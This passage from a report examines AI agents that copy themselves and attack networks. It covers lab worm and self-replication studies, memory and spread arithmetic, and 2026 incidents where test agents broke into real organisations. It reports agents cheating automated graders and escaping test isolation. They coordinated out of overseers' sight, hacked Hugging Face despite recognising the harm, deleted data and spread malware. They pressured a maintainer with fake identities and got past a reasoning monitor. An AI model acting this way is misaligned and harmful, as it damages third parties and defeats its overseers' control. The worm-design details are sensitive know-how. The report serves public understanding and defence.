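The experts' point about size is more useful. They expected that copying hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, which would fill a one-gigabit-per-second connection for 16 minutes. That transfer might well stand out on an office network, but it might not in a data centre where people work on AI, because staff there move files of this size all the time. In some runs the agents downloaded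 the weights from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it, which looks even more like ordinary work.

Watkins worries more about criminals who use such agents than about models that spread on their own initiative. Palisade's results cannot settle which is the greater risk, because they measure only what agents are able to do. According to Air and colleagues, the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by the end of 2025, although success on its tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. In another laboratory's experiment, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, but only after training on documents indicating that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests.

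### A worm that works out its own attacks

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm on a network closer to a real office's. The group, mostly from Toronto and Cambridge, built 33 virtual machines to imitate a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. Each had at least one planted weakness of a kind that real attackers use, such as a default password or an old, unpatched flaw. They released the worm from one machine, left it alone for seven days, and repeated this 15 times. The worm ran on an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single GPU.

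On average, the worm gained full control of 23 of the network's 33 machines and put a working copy of itself on 20, or about 62% of the network. The paper also says it controlled 73.8% of machines, but 23 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure seems to leave out machines whose weakness the worm never found. In some runs, the copies reached a seventh generation.

Each attack had about a 37% chance of complete success, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The worm spread further than this suggests because its copies kept retrying machines where earlier attacks had failed. If attempts were independent, five of them would give a 90% chance of success. The attempts were evidently not independent, because more than a third of the machines still had no copy after a week, even though the researchers had made all of them vulnerable.

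The worm attacked three machines with flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Using published descriptions of these flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Every newly announced flaw might therefore give such a worm another way in until owners installed the fix. Organisations that take months to install fixes would be worse off than they were against WannaCry in 2017.

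However, the worm relied heavily on software written by its makers. This software divided each attack into stages, kept track of what the agent had found, supplied technical advice when relevant and did most of the copying. With this software, the worm copied itself onto 88% of the machines it controlled. When the model had to manage the copying by itself, it kept making errors.

Writing a program that copies itself is still hard for small models, even when no hacking is involved. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), five leading models and two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters wrote one that worked. None of the 18 models the researchers ran on their own computers could do it. But a small model does not need this ability if a person has already written the program. Mirai spread in much the same way, through amateurs running code they could not have written.

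Guan and colleagues restrict access to their code and deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide, so a criminal's version might be harder to detect. They had to contain the worm from outside the virtual machines because it rewrote parts of its own code several times after an attack or a copy failed.

### Some machines run the model and others only send questions

Only five of the 33 machines counted as GPU machines. A copy of the worm on any of the other 28 could not run the model, so it sent prompts to a GPU machine that the worm had already taken over and acted on the responses. If that machine was busy or went offline, the copy used another. Even a device with very little memory could therefore take part in attacks.

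This arrangement answers part of John Thickstun's objection about hardware, but it also makes the GPU machines an obvious first target for defenders. If all of them were disabled, copies of the worm would remain on the other machines but could not work out new attacks, unless the attacker had another GPU machine elsewhere. Without such a backup, Guan and colleagues cannot be right that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not stop the worm.

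It is hard to say how many GPU machines a much larger worm would need. At the test network's ratio of 5 in 33, a worm that controlled 840 million devices, a tenth of those connected in 2017, would need about 127 million. The paper says only that GPUs of the classes it used have shipped "in the millions". But a worm would not have to keep that ratio, which comes from the design of the test. One GPU could serve many more devices if they rarely sent it requests.

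In the main runs, every copy of the worm used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers supplied, because the group had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once. The paper's summary suggests instead that the worm lived on stolen computing power. The researchers tested that separately with GPUs attached to the target machines, and the worm installed the model and launched a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts. The worm could therefore spread through a network and run on the GPUs of machines it had taken over, but the main runs did not test both abilities together for a week. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the worm might have spread more slowly if it had started with only one GPU.

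They also describe the attacker's cost per extra victim as zero, which directly challenges Rob T. Lee's view that the price of computing power restrains a swarm. The GPU's owner pays instead. Air and colleagues put the rental price of an A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, at $1 to $2 an hour. An owner who leaves the chip idle may not notice the intruder until the bill arrives.

### How much memory a model needs

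A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory. The minimum is easy to calculate:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. They can round parameters to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory but makes the model somewhat less accurate. A model with 27 billion parameters therefore needs 54 gigabytes at 16 bits, 27 at 8 bits or 13.5 at 4 bits.

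No leading company publishes the size of its best models, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters. The table compares a model of that size with Palisade's smaller Qwen model.

| | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **27 billion parameters** | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
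| GPUs with 80 GB each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Television boxes with 4 GB each | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| **5 trillion parameters** | 10,000 GB | 5,000 GB | 2,500 GB |
| GPUs with 80 GB each | 125 | 63 | 32 |
| Television boxes with 4 GB each | 2,500 | 1,250 | 625 |

All these figures are too low in practice, because a model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and the device needs some for its own software. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer. At 4 bits per parameter, the model should have taken up half a gigabyte, but the file was 768 megabytes.

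Many home routers and cameras have less than one gigabyte of memory, while the 27-billion-parameter model needs more than 13 gigabytes at 4 bits. Saxton's model might just fit in one gigabyte, but it would not be much use to an attacker. Saxton gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control, and it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

A single A100 graphics card can hold the 27-billion-parameter model at any of the three precisions. A top gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold it at 4 bits, and barely at 8. Homes, universities and offices therefore have machines that could run such a model, as do large data centres.

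A frontier model of 5 trillion parameters would need at least 32 data-centre GPUs with fast connections between them, even in its most compressed form. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take more than five and a half hours, compared with less than two minutes for the 27-billion-parameter model. Dubber and Lazar pointed to thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that nobody noticed in time, but copying this model would mean moving thousands. Watkins's judgement that a model as powerful as Mythos could not currently replicate itself seems right, but the difficulty of copying large models gives no protection against smaller ones.

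### Fifteen television boxes

Cheap devices can also pool their memory. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and spread a model with 26 billion parameters across them. The model ran, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second.

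At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 43 minutes. An attack that required the model to write 100,000 tokens would take about three days. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect that an AI agent spreading this way would need days to double its numbers.

The choice of device makes the experiment more relevant, because criminals already control many such boxes. The botnet that Google said it had dismantled in 2025 included 10 million Android TV devices, enough to hold more than 600,000 copies of the model at 15 devices per copy. However, the model would probably run even more slowly on boxes in different homes, because their connections would be slower than those within one laboratory.

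In another experiment, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to imitate Android devices and told an agent on one of them to spread to the rest. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. No smaller open-weight model completed the whole process. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) cautions that the imitation devices accepted connections without any login and were too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the attack from a separate server.

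Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to show self-replication. He is right that it did not show an agent running on the devices it had taken over. The lack of a login is less artificial than he implies, given how many devices Carna and Mirai entered with factory passwords. Zhou and Freeman describe their results as an upper bound. Saxton quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

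Their results for small models were mixed. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, success at this task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. So a group of agents could get better at spreading without further training. But the small models still made mistakes when combining the steps. Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 only if they keep improving at their past rate.

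### How far open-weight models are behind

An agent that runs on stolen machines will probably use an open-weight model, so its skill depends on how far these models trail the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

If the gap stays the same, open-weight models in March 2027, when Amodei's forecast period begins, will be about as good at hacking as the best closed models were when he published his warning. By the end of the period, they will match the closed models of early 2027. Securing the weights of closed models would therefore delay an attacker by about half a year.

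The gap is wider for models that fit on one GPU, because the best open-weight models are usually much larger. It also depends on which model they are compared with. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B equalled GPT-5.4 within about two months of GPT-5.4's release, but the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded more than twice as often as either. All three attacked targets so easy that the results are weak evidence about hacking a well-defended company.

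Schneier's doubts about refusals apply here too. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time against Palisade's first target, but retraining can stop an open-weight model from refusing.

### From one copy to thousands

Each copy in Palisade's chain took about 54 minutes to make, and Air and colleagues give a range of 30 to 60 minutes. Suppose that a copy takes 50 minutes and that every copy keeps making more. The number of copies then doubles every 50 minutes, and after t minutes it is

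N = 2^(t/50)

Twelve hours (720 minutes) is enough for 14 complete doublings, or 16,384 copies. The number of copies is extremely sensitive to the time each copy takes. At 60 minutes per copy there would be 4,096, and at 30 minutes nearly 17 million.

Nobody has seen an AI agent grow like this. In Palisade's chain each copy attacked only one further server, which at 50 minutes a copy would give 14 new copies in twelve hours. The calculation also assumes that every attack succeeds. If only some do, and a failure takes as long as a success, the number of copies grows by the success rate in each round:

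| Success rate per attack | Copies after 14 rounds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16,384 |
| 81%, as for Opus 4.6 | About 4,000 |
| 33%, as for Qwen3.6-27B | About 55 |
| 6%, as for Opus 4 | About 2 |

A larger assumption is that the agent never runs out of suitable machines. Each copy needs a machine that has enough GPU memory and that the agent can find, reach and break into. There is no published count of such machines. If there were 1,000, the doubling would stop after about eight hours, as Slammer stopped when it had used up its vulnerable machines. Sixteen thousand copies would occupy computing power that rents for at least $16,000 an hour, much of it belonging to people who would notice. The same number of copies of a frontier model with 5 trillion parameters would need more than half a million GPUs.

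The Toronto worm gives a better idea of the pace on a varied network. It spread from one machine to about 21 in a week, which is between four and five doublings. At 50 minutes per doubling, that would have taken less than four hours. The worm was slower partly because it was running out of easy targets, but it would have found fewer of them on a real network, since every machine on the test network had a planted weakness.

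The calculation also leaves out any response by defenders. To stop the growth, they would have to remove half of all copies every 50 minutes, which people are unlikely to manage by examining machines one at a time. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for an organisation to detect an intruder, long enough for 288 doublings. That median covers many intruders who were trying to hide, whereas thousands of agents copying large files and occupying GPUs would be much easier to notice. Cloud providers can also shut down many rented machines at once, but they would need to recognise the pattern within hours and be willing to cut off paying customers.

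Agents that spread through television boxes would leave defenders more time. If their number doubled every three days, they would take about 65 days to reach 3 million devices, the total for the four botnets that police disrupted in March 2026. Internet providers could block the traffic between infected boxes in that time if somebody noticed it.

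## What AI agents have done on live networks

The self-copying agents attacked machines that researchers had set up for them. Other agents have broken into real organisations, some of which were trying to keep intruders out. At one end of the range of public cases, spies used an AI model as an assistant. At the other, agents being tested attacked companies that nobody had told them to attack.

### Attacks that people directed

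In November 2025, Anthropic reported that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers broke into several, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). Anthropic said the agents ran most of the campaign and found unpatched flaws with little human oversight. The Daily Herald reported that China denied any involvement.

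The hackers still had to check Claude's work because, according to Jacob Klein of Anthropic, it sometimes reported getting into a system when it had not (Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude*). This gives some support to the outside researchers who doubted that coding agents were much better than older automated tools, because an attacker who has to verify every success saves less work. But developers were already trying to fix this weakness for their paying customers.

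Attackers who broke into Mexican government agencies used both Claude and ChatGPT to study their targets and develop ways in. They exposed about 150 gigabytes of sensitive data, according to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*. In February 2026 Amazon reported that an attacker with little skill had used AI to get into hundreds of firewalls through weak log-ins. Mirai infected far more devices in much the same way.

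A far smaller case gives the best view of an AI model running a botnet. *Six Minutes to Compromise*, from the security company Trend Micro's TrendAI, analyses about 200 logs from March and April 2026. They record a Russian-speaking man controlling eight computers in a dental clinic through Google's Gemini. He typed requests in Russian, for example to find out which machines were online, and Gemini wrote the software, ran the control server and fixed faults. He wrote 11% of the text in the logs, and the rest came from Gemini.

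The six minutes in the title are the time Gemini took to set up a new control server after security software began blocking the old arrangement, but the hijacked computers did not connect to it. After the man returned from a break, Gemini found the fault and told him to shut down the old server. All the computers had reconnected two hours and 40 minutes after he started, which is still quick for someone who did none of the debugging. Operators of large botnets also have to replace the control servers they lose, and the logs show that a model can do most of that work.

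He also asked Gemini for a program that would spread through networks by itself. Gemini refused, and he moved on to other tasks. The refusal is only modestly reassuring, because Gemini's safeguards had already failed to stop him from running the botnet, and a retrained open-weight model might not have refused.

### Attacks that people launched

In September 2026 Google reported that a criminal group had used a team of AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in less than six hours. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to prefer attacks that are "faster than we can respond to", according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

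Attackers can steal thousands of credentials without taking over thousands of machines. The criminals behind the Uber break-in never used most of the stolen credentials they had. But AI agents could try every stolen password, so a thief's lack of time may no longer protect victims whose passwords would otherwise have gone unused.

A July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government went further into its targets. The agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. That is roughly one account an hour, which is very slow for a worm but fast for this kind of intrusion. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack and called it near-autonomous, so people may have made some of the decisions. In late 2025, specialists had expected fully autonomous attacks in 12 to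 18 months, and this nearly autonomous one came after about eight.

Google suspects a group linked to China of breaking into organisations' cloud accounts and running an open-weight model there. The victims then pay for the computing power, and no AI company can monitor what the model does. Anthony Aguirre warned of a similar arrangement, but in this case people set it up and remained in charge. The case is a problem for Rob T. Lee's argument that running costs and oversight restrain attackers, because this group seems to have avoided both.

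Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* that in October a malicious agent was searching the internet for AI models on unprotected servers and hijacking them. It was recruiting other agents to mine cryptocurrency. A person probably launched the agent, although the headline calls it rogue, because mining pays whoever owns the account.

The target matters more than the mining, because a server that already runs an AI model has the memory and chips that a camera lacks, and the attacker does not have to install anything large on it. Palisade's researchers thought that an escaped agent's main difficulty would be finding such machines. Owners who leave them open to strangers make the search easier, and the Toronto worm showed that a few such machines can do the planning for many weaker ones.

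### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters. The agents had reduced safeguards and should have had no contact with each other or the internet. They got around both restrictions through flaws in shared software that OpenAI provided for installing programs.

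The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents found each other on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Those 1,200 were at most about 6% of the agents OpenAI had started. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it.

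Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, and the agents had little to gain there. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already worked out the hidden strings by cheating. Their written reasoning shows they expected the automated grader to check how they had found the strings, so they looked for ways to fool it.

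Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for ready-made solutions. Either way, the attack was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the grader never ran the check the agents were trying to defeat.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online. The next day the agents combined stolen access with previously unknown flaws and began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. They reached dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data. The agents carried out about 17,600 actions over five days and also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*.

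The credentials were an old weakness, but finding new flaws and linking them took at least a professional's skill. Jack Cable described the agents' hacking as rudimentary, and this is the main exception.

The group also worked together better than its improvised start would suggest. One agent, while active, gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for others. But they also got in each other's way, and one complained that another group had ignored its requests to pause. Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much the coordination helped. They found faked entries in about 7% of the agents' records, all on a small scale. When the agents wrote about tampering, their target was always the automated grader, never people, which is a smaller step than hiding from a security team.

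Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at once, including every attack coordinator the investigators had identified. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, about two days after they first ran code on its servers, and announced a break-in on 16 July.

OpenAI did not notice the activity until 19 July, when an alert flagged unusual use of credentials on its own systems. By then the agents had begun attacking OpenAI's internal network, and they gained full control of a research cluster that day. OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. It says neither its customers' data nor its products were affected.

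Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the shared software. The security staff rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, but the people leading the response did not know the board existed. When the tests resumed, the agents built another message board.

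The investigators describe several limits to METR's figures. OpenAI set the scope, which left out the attack on its own network, and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. There were so many records that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read them. The main counts are probably sound, because they come from the message board itself and from about 1,300 records of single agents' runs, although many of those records lack a small part of the activity. The investigation did not cover how typical this behaviour was.

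### Wikis, old divorce records and a hundred notifications

Agents have also left messages for other agents on public websites. On 7 September Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki this way. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers who traced it concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI apparently did not tell the public at the time.

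Two days later Fortune (2026) described nearly 30 edits that agents had made to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. On text-sharing sites, agents had exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. At Vanderbilt University they had requested a single news page tens of thousands of times. Most of this was a nuisance, and none of it gave the agents control of a machine. But it shows how easily agents can find free places to store notes for each other, which would help a swarm that had lost its own servers.

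Transluce, an AI research group, worked with Cable's company Corridor on the case of AI agents that probed American and Canadian government websites. Some of the agents were doing routine tasks unrelated to security. Sabin describes one that was looking for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s. When it met an obstacle, it began testing the website for flaws as another way to get the records. Unlike agents in a hacking test, it had not been told to hack.

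By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity during training and testing. Four Australian government bodies were among them, according to Zahn in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. OpenAI told these organisations that agents may have accessed their systems. In many of the newly reported cases the agents were using public websites and databases, so the number is not a count of break-ins.

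In October, OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of records (Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026)), which it had said could take months. It called the Hugging Face case the most severe it had found so far, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

### Four break-ins by Claude

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had instructions to break into fictional targets and retrieve a hidden string, and Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access. An outside company had built the test environments, and a mistake in the set-up had left them connected to the internet.

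In each case Claude mostly used basic methods:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data, and it deleted some records.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public registry that programmers install software from. The registry's own security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 computers had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that computer to get further into the company's systems.
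- An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic found these three cases on 24 July, the earliest of them from April. Neither of the two victims it could reach had noticed anything. Its first search missed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which came to light in August. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. So a single agent could go unnoticed for months by both its victim and its developer, while 700 agents attacking one company attracted attention within days. Botnets run by people are limited in the same way, because larger ones are harder to hide.

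Whether these attacks were self-started is debatable. People asked Claude to break into something, but nobody asked it to attack these organisations. "Self-started" accurately describes the attacks on these real targets, as long as it does not imply that Claude had a goal of its own. Anthropic found no sign of such a goal, and no attempt by Claude to copy itself elsewhere or work with other agents.

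### A test with the internet left on

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July 2026, while testing seven models on a hacking challenge. It ran the challenge 122 times, and it deliberately gave the models internet access and had their developers' filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

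In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Mythos 5 also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They have found no evidence of real-world harm, but they warn that in several cases it was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on somebody being vigilant.

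Some of the agents had faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible, much like the unsolved tasks at OpenAI. This cannot fully explain the rule-breaking, because other agents broke the rules when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

| Agents | Main weakness used | What they reached | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, at Hugging Face | Exposed credentials and unknown flaws | Dozens of one company's servers | Hugging Face within days, OpenAI about a week later |
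| Claude Opus 4.7 | Basic security gaps | One company's database | Anthropic, in its July search |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Trust in a public software registry | 15 computers, then one company's systems | The registry within an hour, Anthropic in its July search |
| Unreleased Claude model | Exposed credentials and a well-known type of flaw | One company's application | Anthropic, in its July search |
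| Mythos 5, in AISI's test | People's trust in strangers | No confirmed harm | AISI after three days |

### Careless tests or a warning about the agents

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade regards the Hugging Face attack as negligence, and Vishal Misra largely agrees. "No security engineer would ever let that system run," Misra told Ortutay. He added that the agents communicated with each other because OpenAI had rewarded them for it. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos said the attack was more about containment than about the attacker, and argued that the outcome still depends on the security basics of the past 30 years.

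OpenAI's own findings support much of this. The company believes that the unauthorised messages grew out of training in which it let agents work together. It also found that its training had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating. Its staff had several weeks of warning signs.

Carelessness explains how the agents reached real targets much better than it explains what they did there. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

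Anthropic's change of mind is the most useful evidence in this dispute. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, varying the evidence that the targets were real. Stronger evidence made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to Claude's biased reasoning and recklessness.

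In its first report on its own incident, the UK institute AISI could not yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional test. The early analysis was mixed.

Each company also has an interest in how people see these events. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's technical report calls the Hugging Face incident the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". Calling it new may draw attention away from the missed warnings. Anthropic's revised view is more believable because it reflects worse on the company's product than its first view did, but Anthropic also cites the incidents to support its case for slowing AI development.

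Ordinary users' agents won't necessarily behave this way. All the break-ins above happened in hacking tests without the usual filters, and Anthropic found that the filters on a model it has released would have blocked the three main Claude incidents. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. That is still high, but the newer models took these actions only after correctly writing that the situation was simulated.

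Other safeguards worked less well. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had concluded that nothing was real, and the monitor accepted that conclusion.

Isolating tests properly would prevent most of these incidents, so the charge of negligence is fair. Isolation would not help with agents that need the internet for their work, such as the one looking for divorce records. Their developers depend on filters, monitoring and the model's own restraint, which was unreliable in the summer of 2026.

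### No lasting botnet that nobody asked for

No AI agent is publicly known to have built a lasting botnet unasked. OpenAI's agents controlled part of one company's systems for days, but they did not assemble a network of hijacked home devices. They also kept running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could end the activity by stopping the tests. The dental clinic botnet lasted longer, but it had only eight computers and a man directed it.

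The agents' communication lasted longer than any other part of the Hugging Face episode. It began in May, moved between several sites and resumed after OpenAI unknowingly wiped the message board. Individual agents came and went, but each new one could continue from where the others had stopped. The agents maintained this continuity, which human operators provide in a botnet, for about two months, though on machines and websites that other people kept running.

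The lack of a known case is weaker evidence than it seems. The agents were trying to pass tests, and keeping control of thousands of cameras would not have helped them, so nobody has yet seen what they would do if it would help. The searches are also incomplete. AI companies and researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models went beyond the limits of their tests, according to Sabin, and some victims learned of a break-in only because the developer told them. A large botnet would be harder to overlook than a single break-in, though, because it has to keep contacting its devices and internet providers can see the traffic.
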